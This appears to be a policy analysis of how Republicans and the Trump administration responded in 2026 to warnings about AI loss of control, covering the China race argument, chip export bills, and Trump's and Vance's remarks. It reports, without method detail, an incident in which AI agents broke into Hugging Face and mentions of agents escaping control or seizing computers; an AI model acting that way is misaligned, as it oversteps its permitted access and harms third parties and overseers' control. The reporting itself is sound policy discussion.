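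This doesn't answer Musk, who was talking about machines that nobody controls. The nationality of the company that made such a machine would protect no one. Cruz's point about values has the same weakness, because it assumes that whichever country wins can control what it builds. A surveillance system serves the Chinese Communist Party only while the party can direct it, and an American system reflects free speech and individual choice only if its developers can make it do so.

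The line makes better sense if the robots are weapons. A country whose rival has better automated weapons or better tools for cyberattack is in danger even if every system on both sides obeys orders. Cruz's explanation in September 2026, which mentioned tools for defence, fits this reading. This is a serious argument about deliberate use by an enemy, but it does not address the risk that Musk put at 10 to 20 percent.

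Someone who accepts that both dangers exist has to compare them, and Cruz hasn't offered a comparison. To use invented numbers, suppose that racing carries a 10 percent chance of a machine takeover, and that a slower pace would halve that chance but make a Chinese lead 30 percentage points more likely. Slowing down then removes 5 points of one risk and adds 30 points of the other, so racing is the better choice only if a Chinese lead is at least a sixth as bad as a takeover. If slowing down would remove only half a point of takeover risk, a Chinese lead need be only a sixtieth as bad. People who agree that a takeover would be worse can still disagree about policy because they disagree about how much a slower pace would reduce that risk.

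Cruz's claim that China sets no safety limits is relevant to that quantity. Chinese developers could also lose control of a system, and the consequences would reach other countries. If American caution only lets less careful companies take the lead, it may lower the world's risk very little, or even raise it. This is a better reason to worry about a Chinese lead than anything in the killer robots remark, but only for people who take loss of control seriously.

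The idea that someone can "win" AI also contains a tension. Many in the industry believe that the first company to master recursive self-improvement will pull ahead too fast for anyone to catch up. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the same process could also carry AI beyond human control. A politician who thinks the race is decisive for that reason has accepted the mechanism that worries safety researchers most. If AI improves more gradually and rivals stay close together, a runaway system is less likely, but a few months' delay also matters less. The China argument is most persuasive in a case between these two, where a modest lead in cyber weapons proves decisive in a war without any runaway improvement.

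### Caution without losing the lead

Cruz accepts some rules. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reported that he had called for "rules and guardrails" while describing efforts to slow AI down as an "impossible endeavor". He was also working with Thune and Klobuchar on their bill against catastrophic risks. On 15 September he told Roll Call that his committee was "working hard" on a possible session to amend and vote on AI legislation, and that the question was whether the parties could agree. The title of his committee's page on two policy summits he attended in 2025, *‘We Must Do Both:’ Commerce Chairman Ted Cruz Talks AI Acceleration*, sums up his position.

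One reply to the China argument is to regulate only the worst risks, and the senator best known for that argument seems to agree. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill led by Jay Obernolte of California, takes this approach. Companies that train the most capable models would have to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Those that only use other companies' tools would have the lightest duties, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A hospital that buys a scheduling assistant, for example, has little effect on who leads in AI, and the bill would mostly leave it alone.

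Opponents can correctly answer that the companies with the heaviest duties are the same ones that hold the lead over China, and no drafting can avoid this. A safety test that could never delay a model would only report results, so any rule with force will sometimes slow a frontier company down. Cruz's distinction between guardrails and slowing down is therefore a matter of degree. But if, by his own figures, China needs six months to catch up with an American industry that has stopped entirely, a review lasting a few weeks, or a somewhat slower pace, would use up only part of the lead. Cruz was arguing against a shutdown, while Amodei asked for a slower pace in an essay that appeared two days later.

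Johnson left the decision to slow down to the companies. They "can self-police", he said on 15 September, and "If they want to slow it down, they should." In the same remarks he said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, had likewise told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened. But China gains the same ground whether American companies slow down by choice or by law. Companies can end a voluntary slowdown faster than Congress can repeal a law, and they may judge better when to do it, but those are arguments about who should decide. Anyone who believes that losing a few months to China would be a disaster should want to talk the companies out of slowing down.

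Another reply is that China might slow down too. On 14 September China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's control of the country, which would give Beijing its own reason for caution. Some Chinese experts also fear a loss of control. At an event hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, the researcher Zeng Yi said that no one yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. According to the transcript published by Pekingnology, he also said that he and Xue Lan, another Chinese scholar at the event, had backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence.

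None of this commits the Chinese state. Its foreign ministry responded to the American debate that same week by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A government afraid of losing power might censor chatbots strictly and still develop its other AI as fast as it can. An agreement would therefore have to let each side check on the other, and if the checks were poor, the side that kept its word would fall behind. KSL reported that Trump said in November he had agreed on "joint guardrails" with China but did not specify them, so it is too early to use the talks as evidence for either side of the argument.

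The last reply is to keep advanced chips out of China. Companies train frontier models on thousands of these chips, mostly of American design, and a rival with fewer of them has more trouble keeping up. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful. In a critique of Cruz's proposal to let AI companies apply for relief from existing regulations, Lawfare argued more generally that deregulation can help AI development, but that some effective ways of competing with China add rules.

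### Chip exports as a test of consistency

Chip policy helps distinguish concern about China from dislike of regulation. A politician who opposes safety rules because America's lead is small and worth protecting should support strict limits on chip exports, even though those limits, like safety rules, are regulations that cost American companies money.

In December 2025, however, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the chipmaker's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers the licensing records that Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026. The records show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by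 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

Mast's predecessor as chairman, Michael McCaul of Texas, told Fox News, "We are arming China by selling these chips," according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The records show that sales were approved, but none of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. McCaul's criticism fairly describes what the administration was willing to allow, but the records don't show how much computing power China gained.

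Republicans in Congress had been pressing for limits before the records came out. In 2025 Jim Banks of Indiana sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before sellers could ship them to China. Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got the measure removed from that year's defence bill. In January 2026 Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the bill as introduced would have given Congress at least 30 days' notice of certain licences so that it could pass a resolution to block them.

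Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both said they supported adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

On 3 December Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including three chip measures in the defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, this was the last approval the measures needed from congressional negotiators.

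| Measure | What it would do, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
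| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, first through talks with allies and then through controls that also bind foreign companies |

These measures were not yet law. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century, and Trump had to sign it. Negotiators had also softened some of the terms. Lau and colleagues described a November version of the AI OVERWATCH Act as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped foreign companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the December version would let them do so with American permission.

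The sales ban would also leave the original dispute largely unsettled. Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, so a ban set at the Blackwell level would not by itself reverse Trump's December 2025 decision. Trump has repeatedly said he doesn't want China to buy Blackwells, so on that point Congress would be writing his stated position into law.

In his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress to pass the defence bill without the measures so as not to harm the American chip industry. Defenders of chip sales to China also argue that Chinese companies unable to buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will then have more money to improve its own chips. This may be right over ten years, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that America is six months ahead and must not lose any of that lead, because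 the sales would give Chinese companies the chips now.

In a post on X in November 2026, former senator Mitt Romney wrote that the country had skipped safeguards to stay ahead of China while selling China the chips it would need to get ahead. He thought this "Smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse." He gave no evidence of corruption in the post, but the administration's two policies do contradict each other. Mast, Banks and McCaul were more consistent, since they applied their worry about China to a large American company that was lobbying against them. The administration's inconsistency suggests that its officials valued the lead over China less than their speeches implied, though it doesn't make the China argument wrong.

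### The charge that warnings serve the companies

The other Republican argument is that AI companies would gain from the rules they request, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger. On this view, Congress should discount the companies' warnings and refuse the rules.

Cruz made similar arguments in 2024, while Democrats still ran the Senate. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused large technology companies and the "Radical Left" of working together towards regulation that would hurt entrepreneurs. He preferred narrow laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets revenge pornography and deepfakes.

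Sacks has made the charge more often than most. In August 2025, when he was still Trump's AI czar, he wrote on X that the "doomer" forecasts had proved wrong, because the leading models had clustered at similar levels instead of one improving itself and leaving the others behind. That October he accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that suited it. Several companies' leading models are still at similar levels, as he said, but by September 2026 AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and Amodei gave that as a reason to slow down.

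On the night Amodei's essay appeared, Sacks answered with a longer post. He said that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported their decision "to be responsible". But he told them to stop pretending they needed permission, relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they faced huge liability if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

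Between them, Sacks and Cruz allege three kinds of gain, and the evidence for each is different.

Rules may burden small companies more than large ones, which can more easily hire lawyers and auditors, so a general licensing requirement could protect the incumbents. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the heaviest duties would fall on the companies that have been issuing the warnings. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that the bill's audit requirements would depend on a company's revenue and resources. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still face compliance costs, but the concern is much weaker for this bill than for a licence that every developer would need.

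The allegation that the companies want antitrust relief has the firmest basis. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei did ask for government help where the law prevented an agreement on pace. Companies allowed to coordinate on safety could also coordinate on prices or on keeping others out. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to the rest, and Sacks's advice to act alone does not address that problem. A government limit on pace would make an agreement among the companies unnecessary, but Sacks opposed that as well.

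Approval by a regulator can also protect a company from lawsuits. In medicine, for example, federal approval of certain high-risk devices blocks many claims under state law. Congress can prevent this by writing into a statute that compliance is no defence, and Sacks's objection is a reason to insist on such a clause. If his remark about liability describes the companies' motives correctly, they believe in at least part of the danger, because a company fears being sued over a devastating cyberattack only if it thinks its product might help to cause one.

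Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio criticized Amodei on different grounds in a letter on 5 October, objecting to his "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Investors were discussing a valuation near $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to put their savings into Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction.

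Moreno objected to statements by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and by Amodei, who had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He called such comments "panic-inducing" and wanted Amodei to talk more about how the technology could defend the country. In the passages Stan reported, Moreno complained about the effect of the estimates but did not argue that they were too high.

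His letter is also hard to reconcile with the claim that alarm is good for business. A chief executive who wanted the best price for his shares would not normally tell buyers that the product might kill them. Amodei may expect the warnings to make Claude look powerful, which could attract some investors, but his motive is at least harder to read than Sacks suggests. Altman's motive is similarly unclear, since he announced that OpenAI would put off its own listing until 2027 over safety concerns. Trump asked on 14 September who had ever seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that could bankrupt them, and even that question counts against the idea that they expected to profit from it.

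Some Republicans, including Thune, were suspicious of Democrats as well as the companies. RedState pointed to a private meeting at which Barack Obama told leading Democrats that he would make AI the "centerpiece" of his agenda if he were running again. With an election approaching, Democrats had a reason to talk loudly about AI, but that doesn't explain why three House Republicans signed the letter asking Johnson for immediate action.

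### Motive and evidence

A person's motive affects how far to trust their word, especially when nobody else can check it, such as when a company describes an unreleased model. Hubinger's 10 percent and Amodei's 25 percent are also judgements that nobody else can check, so a sceptic can reasonably give them little weight.

Other evidence doesn't depend on trusting the companies. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, and outside researchers examined the agents' messages afterwards. Zeng Yi has nothing to gain from an American antitrust exemption. This evidence falls well short of proving that AI could destroy humanity, but anyone who wants to dismiss it has to show what is wrong with it.

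Companies that oppose rules have interests too. At the hearing on 3 December, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat Banks's chip bill. Nvidia and other companies had also said through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. Three days before the hearing, when Congress was close to requiring tracking, Nvidia announced that some of its overseas customers would have to use software that can track the location of its processors. Self-interest was as good a reason to doubt Nvidia's claim about feasibility as it is to doubt Amodei's warnings.

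Suspicion of the companies is more useful in deciding what a law should contain. It gives Congress good reason to refuse an antitrust exemption unless it comes with close supervision, to keep companies from choosing their own auditors, and to ensure that passing a test does not protect them from lawsuits. Josh Hawley shares this distrust and, by roughly the same reasoning, concludes that companies should be liable for the harm their agents cause. Sacks had also cited product liability, but to argue that the companies needed no new approval process, whereas Hawley wanted Congress to pass a new law.

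## What Trump, Vance and their officials have said

Donald Trump has at different times called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing in the world and called the fear of it a hoax. His claims about the race with China and the wealth AI will bring have hardly changed. Vice President JD Vance has said more than Trump about which dangers he believes in, and they do not include a takeover by machines.

### Trump before September 2026

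In February 2024, while running for president, Trump told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that AI might be the most dangerous thing there was and that he saw no real solution to it. He gave the example of a fake video that showed him promoting a product. On Logan Paul's podcast that June, he again called the technology alarming and talked about deepfakes. He also described AI as a superpower and said that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and that the country would need far more electricity.

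He was alarmed in these interviews, but his examples were of people using AI to deceive others. A faked endorsement is a very different risk from a biological weapon, and even more different from a system that its makers can't switch off. His later denial that AI will take over the world therefore doesn't flatly contradict what he said in 2024.

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. Most warnings about AI and biological weapons are instead about AI helping attackers. Trump added that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous.

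That November he asked for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", in a statement quoted by Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). He blamed the states for the harms he named, accusing them of threatening a "Growth Engine" with overregulation and of trying to build diversity ideology into AI models.

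By the following spring he was talking almost entirely about benefits. In an interview with Newsmax (2026) on 30 April, he predicted "tremendous numbers of jobs" and cures for diseases. He conceded that individual factories might employ fewer people, but expected many more factories. He said China badly wanted the lead and would not get it "as long as we're smart".

### From "a little gear" to "hoax"

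Trump gave his most direct answer about machines turning on people in an interview with Bev Turner of the British channel GB News on 2 September 2026 (Roll Call, *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump*, 2026). He said it was going to be fine. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," he added (Raw Story, *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst*, 2026). He then acted out disliking a robot and stopping it, saying "a little gear, boom."

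Trump gave this answer six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and six days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it shows what he thought after the breach but not how he reacted to Coxon. The clip spread about a week after he spoke, and The Poke's *Donald Trump was asked how he'd stop AI destroying humanity* (2026), a humour piece, presented it as his response to that week's apocalyptic warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders replied on X that there would be no "little gear" to protect humanity.

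Trump assumed that people would have a way to stop a dangerous machine. Two weeks later John Kennedy tried to pass a bill that would have required companies to build in a way to stop their systems. Both men favored the same remedy, but they disagreed about whether companies would provide it without a law. Trump also seems to have been picturing a physical robot, which is easier to stop than software like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

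Trump admitted to Turner that AI had some negatives but said they would be fixed, according to Standart's *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian account of the broadcast. When Turner raised the possible loss of millions of jobs, Trump predicted millions of new ones, saying that people make the computers and that the process would always start with people. Recursive self-improvement makes it less certain that the process will always start with people.

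On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump about Coxon's warning. According to LBC's *Trump dismisses call for AI slow-down*, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Basu (2026) pointed out in *Washington's AI paralysis* that it was unclear whom he meant, because the calls to slow down were coming from the heads of America's leading AI companies.

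He also telephoned the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, where he first used the word "hoax", which came to define his position. HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* quotes him as saying "The robots are not going to be taking over the world" and "The whole thing is a hoax." He compared data centres to oil and said that they made both people and states wealthy.

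Trump repeated these points in his posts of 14 September. He called AI takeover a "HOAX", said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports another post in which he attributed the concern to America's large lead and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

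Trump gave no technical reason why an AI takeover would be impossible. He came closest to an argument when he compared the warnings to those about global warming, "where everyone was going to be dead by now", in a post reproduced in The Poke's *Donald Trump said that the only control needed over AI* (2026). He then listed the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, grouping the AI warnings with Democrats' attacks on him, although Elon Musk, who had led his government cost-cutting drive in 2025, was among those issuing them. Trump also responded to the version of the claim that was easiest to dismiss. HotHardware noted that he wrote of "robots marching" to get rid of humanity, whereas Amodei worried about a swarm of agents seizing computers across the internet.

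One post was in tension with the rest. Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", naming Amodei, and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", the Los Angeles Times reported. He did not say which powers he meant. The Associated Press connected the claim to the government's earlier disputes with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk and the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. It's hard to see what Trump stopped if the danger is imaginary, though he may have meant dangers other than takeover, such as cyberattacks or disloyalty to the military. He did not draw that distinction.

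### "Super Intelligence" and guardrails with China

On 26 September, twelve days after the posts, Trump told reporters on the White House lawn that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was speaking as a three-day summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, ended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him estimating the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and saying that some people put it at two. He said he preferred not to share the technology, because a country in the lead doesn't "open it up".

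His estimate is two to four times the six months that Ted Cruz had cited earlier that month, and a lead that long would leave more time for safety testing. Trump nevertheless used it as a reason not to slow down at all, arguing that foreign rivals wanted to stop American progress.

The same day, he explained why he had begun to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* interprets the change as a response to a branding problem. Both explanations are about how the old name sounds, and neither suggests that he chose the new one because he expected AI to surpass people.

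On 29 September, after lunch with technology executives at the White House, Trump announced that the name had "officially" changed from AI to SI. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) records the exchange. A reporter asked who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, and Trump replied, "It's not AI, it's SI." Another reporter asked whether the accord he had just signed with the companies was binding in any way. "I think it's morally binding, yeah," he said. A third asked what his intelligence advisers had said a bad actor could do with the technology. He first described what a good actor could do, mostly in medicine.

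Trump was less evasive in an interview with *TIME*. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that he had threatened penalties over rogue AI agents. Asked about the government taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Both ideas would give the executive branch a larger role in the industry, but he offered no plan for either and was tentative about the second.

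After returning from Asia, where he had met Xi again, Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". He said Xi also liked the name super intelligence. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described the agreement as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details or timetable.

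In November Trump admitted, in a half-joke, that AI might be too powerful, but this was less of a break with his earlier position than it sounded. American and Chinese officials had already begun a dialogue on AI by 24 September, when Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while the talks went on. Further talks had also been scheduled for November at the September summit. In the same November appearance, Trump urged communities to accept data centres, said he would not let American companies build them abroad, and defended selling China "older chips".

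The one specific commitment concerned military AI. The American government said that Trump and Xi both believed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Such a promise would limit what generals hand over to machines, but it would do little about an agent that escapes from a company's test.

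### Vance

Vance's distrust of companies that ask for regulation predates his vice presidency. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024, days before Trump picked him as his running mate, Vance, then a senator from Ohio, complained that the heads of large technology companies kept warning Congress of terrible dangers and asking for quick rules. He worried that rules written under that pressure would help the companies already in the lead and hurt consumers.

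Vance gave his first big speech abroad as vice president at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the governments there that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that hand-wringing would not win the future. He added that this did not mean abandoning every safety concern. He also said governments should ask who would benefit from safety rules when a dominant company requests them.

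The next month he spoke at a Washington summit held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek report of the event, he said people were too afraid of AI replacing jobs. He compared AI to the cash machine, which put some bank tellers out of work but, he said, led to better-paid jobs.

Vance's most open-minded remarks came in May 2025, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by AI forecasters in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance did not dispute the premise. He answered that he didn't know, and said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

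Vance sounded more certain on 14 September 2026, the day of Trump's posts, when he told the *New York Post* that he saw no evidence that artificial general intelligence would destroy human life. Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*, a Romanian summary of the interview, reports that he was much more worried about a slow, steady intrusion on privacy than about killer robots. He also feared that AI would widen inequality, and thought the wealth gaps of the Industrial Revolution had helped produce fascism and communism in Europe. As for the companies' requests, he objected to any regulation that would protect them from antitrust law, though he was willing to work with them to reduce risks.

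That week he also told the AI companies on the All-In podcast, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," in remarks quoted in The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. He said that if it was too late to stop, they should build defences and share them. He complained that Anthropic's newest models included a hacking tool while companies desperate to defend themselves against it could not get access.

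Vance said that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest and that this was "not about regulatory capture", whereas David Sacks had accused the companies of self-interest. Vance was less fair in describing Amodei's proposal as a "one-world governance structure". The closest proposal in Amodei's essay was an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments, which resembles the joint guardrails that Trump announced two months later.

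Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, relaying the *Guardian*, treated Vance's willingness to consider a real risk as a departure from Trump. The two men did differ in tone, and Vance did not call anyone's fears a hoax, but they were close on policy. Vance's "stop" was advice to companies, and he proposed nothing that would make them follow it. He also did not address what China would do if they stopped, a question he had raised with Douthat.

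Vance came closest to describing loss of control as a present problem on 23 September, in an interview with the conservative broadcaster Steve Deace. TheBlaze's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026) reported that he said people must keep AI tools "subservient to human operators" and that he got "a little worried" when companies announced they had lost control of them. He proposed holding the companies accountable.

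A week later he seemed to say the opposite. After the White House meeting, he said many Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "That's actually not gonna happen," he said. But IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* quotes him as adding that people might build AI tools without being careful about their responsibility to make products that work and "don't hurt people". He named hacking as the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far.

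The remarks are consistent if Vance regards a loss of control as bad engineering. On that view, a company whose agents break into another firm has built, and perhaps sold, a faulty product, and courts can hold it liable while competitors can take its customers. Vance said he wanted to try product liability and competition first, because they had worked before, and to add regulation carefully if they failed.

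Vance and the researchers he calls doomers disagree mostly about whether careful engineering is enough. Penalties for carelessness will produce safe systems if any competent company can keep its systems under control. But Zeng Yi argued at Sanders's event that nobody yet knows how to control systems much more capable than today's, and if that is true, a careful company could fail too. As with Hawley's similar proposal, starting with liability is sensible only when failures are small enough to learn from.

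In early December Vance spoke about the economy again, at Samford University in Alabama. AiF's *Вэнс*, a Russian newspaper account, paraphrases him as saying that robots would not take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country. He said super intelligence could bring prosperity or extreme inequality, depending on what Americans decided. He probably meant AI in general, since the administration was by then using "super intelligence," Trump's name for it. According to Nakanune.RU's *Вэнс* (2026), he also asked Congress to pass a law protecting free speech in the age of AI and said the threat was already urgent.

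This is where Vance's position has changed most since March 2025. He still rejects the idea that AI will replace workers en masse, but he has dropped the cheerful story about bank tellers and now warns that the gains may go to a few owners. When asked about extinction, he first said he did not know whether America could pause AI development, and later said there was no such threat to pause for.

### Other officials

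In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment, "alignment" being researchers' word for making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Acknowledging the second risk and judging it smaller is a more serious position than denying it, but whether he is right depends on how imperfect the alignment is and what weapons the system can use.

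In September the Defense Department made a cruder public contribution, posting a graphic on X, apparently made with AI, that promoted "AI-First" and promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", the Los Angeles Times reported. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its donors paid for much of the early research on extinction risk from AI, and some of Anthropic's founders had ties to it. With the slogan, the department called the people worried about AI un-American without addressing whether their worry was correct. Musk and the Republicans who had called for guardrails were hardly part of the movement.

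Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Vance raised a similar objection a year later when he complained about one-world governance. A deal between Trump and Xi could be consistent with this position, because the two governments would keep control themselves.

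The cabinet's best-documented disagreement is about China. KJZZ reported in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips there while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish, and that Trump had acknowledged both views. An official's position on chips is weak evidence of whether he thinks AI could escape control, since he might want to keep the best chips from China purely for military reasons.

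### Three readings of Trump's record

Trump's statements could mean that he doesn't believe in the danger, that he believes in it but wants sole authority over it, or that he says whatever seems necessary to satisfy investors and voters. The dates of the statements help distinguish between these explanations.

| Statement | He denies the danger | He wants sole authority | He follows markets and voters |
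|---|---|---|---|
| AI may be the most dangerous thing there is (February 2024) | Against, though about fakes | No bearing | No bearing |
| "A little gear" (2 September 2026) | Partly for | No bearing | Against, as it came before the uproar |
| "HOAX" and the president as guardrail (14 September) | For | For | For on markets, against on voters |
| The accord is "morally binding" (29 September) | Weakly against | Mixed | For |
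| Penalties and possible stakes in companies (1 October) | Against | For | Unclear |
| "Too super" and "joint guardrails" (20 November) | Against | For | Possible, but after the election |

Denial best explains what Trump said in the first half of September. Between the GB News interview and the posts, he repeatedly told different audiences that machines would not take over. But denial is too simple an account of his whole record, because he also told the UN that AI could be dangerous, told Turner that it had negatives, and claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing bad things. He can deny a takeover while accepting that AI has other dangers, and Vance's position is roughly the same. Only the November remark seems to go further, and "too super" is too vague to establish that Trump had changed his mind about a takeover.

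Trump's position predated the fall in stocks on the morning of 14 September. He had been relaxed about rogue machines on 2 September, and he dismissed the warnings in Ireland on 13 September, when American exchanges were closed. Markets still gave him an obvious motive to dismiss them. The Associated Press noted that AI construction had supplied a large share of economic growth in his second term, and that stocks slipped on the 14th at the prospect of a slower buildout. Fear of a larger fall may have made him more outspoken.

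The election is a weaker explanation for what he said about takeover. Seven weeks before the vote, AI was already a liability for his party. A president following the voters would have sounded more worried, but he sounded less worried. He did make concessions on data centres, which voters blamed for higher electricity bills. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House promoted a pledge to protect households from higher rates and that Trump tried to make the centres pay energy dividends to their neighbours. Joint guardrails with China came 17 days after Republicans lost both chambers, too late to win votes in that election, and the talks behind them had begun well before it. A wave of technology outages, after which Trump replaced the White House cyber director, is at least as likely as the election to have prompted the guardrails.

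The second reading fits more of the statements than the others do, provided it leaves out the claim that Trump privately accepts the danger. The Associated Press compared the guardrail post to his 2016 promise that "I alone can fix it". He presented the president as the guardrail, insisted that he already had the powers he needed, talked of penalties and ownership stakes, and described the arrangement with China as one between "the two of us". His demand for a single federal standard also fits, since it would have taken power from the states. The accord fits less well, because a president determined to control the companies would presumably have asked for more than a moral obligation, unless he valued having them make that promise to him personally.

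A preference for personal control doesn't require any particular belief about AI. Trump has also dealt personally with foreign leaders and company heads over tariffs. Congress has not sent him a bill on catastrophic risks that binds the companies and gives the president no discretion. Such a bill would be a better test of his views on AI, because he would have to sign it or veto it.

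## Incidents, voters and money as causes of the shift

More Republicans seem to have talked about losing control of AI in September 2026 than at any earlier time, but the evidence for a rise is weak. A proper count would collect every member's speeches, press releases and posts over several years, pick out those about loss of control, and compare the parties month by month. MS NOW's canvass falls far short of that because its reporters asked about AI in a single week. Tech Policy Press, an online journal, tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies. Lau and colleagues list the tracker's topics, which range from chips to surveillance, but the tracker doesn't measure how often each party warns about AI. Reporters asking more questions may explain some of the apparent rise.

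### The breach and the warnings that followed

Several Republicans had spoken about AI's dangers long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. John Kennedy, Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley did so in 2023, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran in 2024, and Marjorie Taylor Greene in 2025. Most of them worried about people misusing AI or companies escaping lawsuits. The main exception was Hawley, whose September 2025 testing bill with Richard Blumenthal named loss of control. Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act also came before the breach, but only by a month, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The breach may have made these members more outspoken, but it can't have caused their initial concern.

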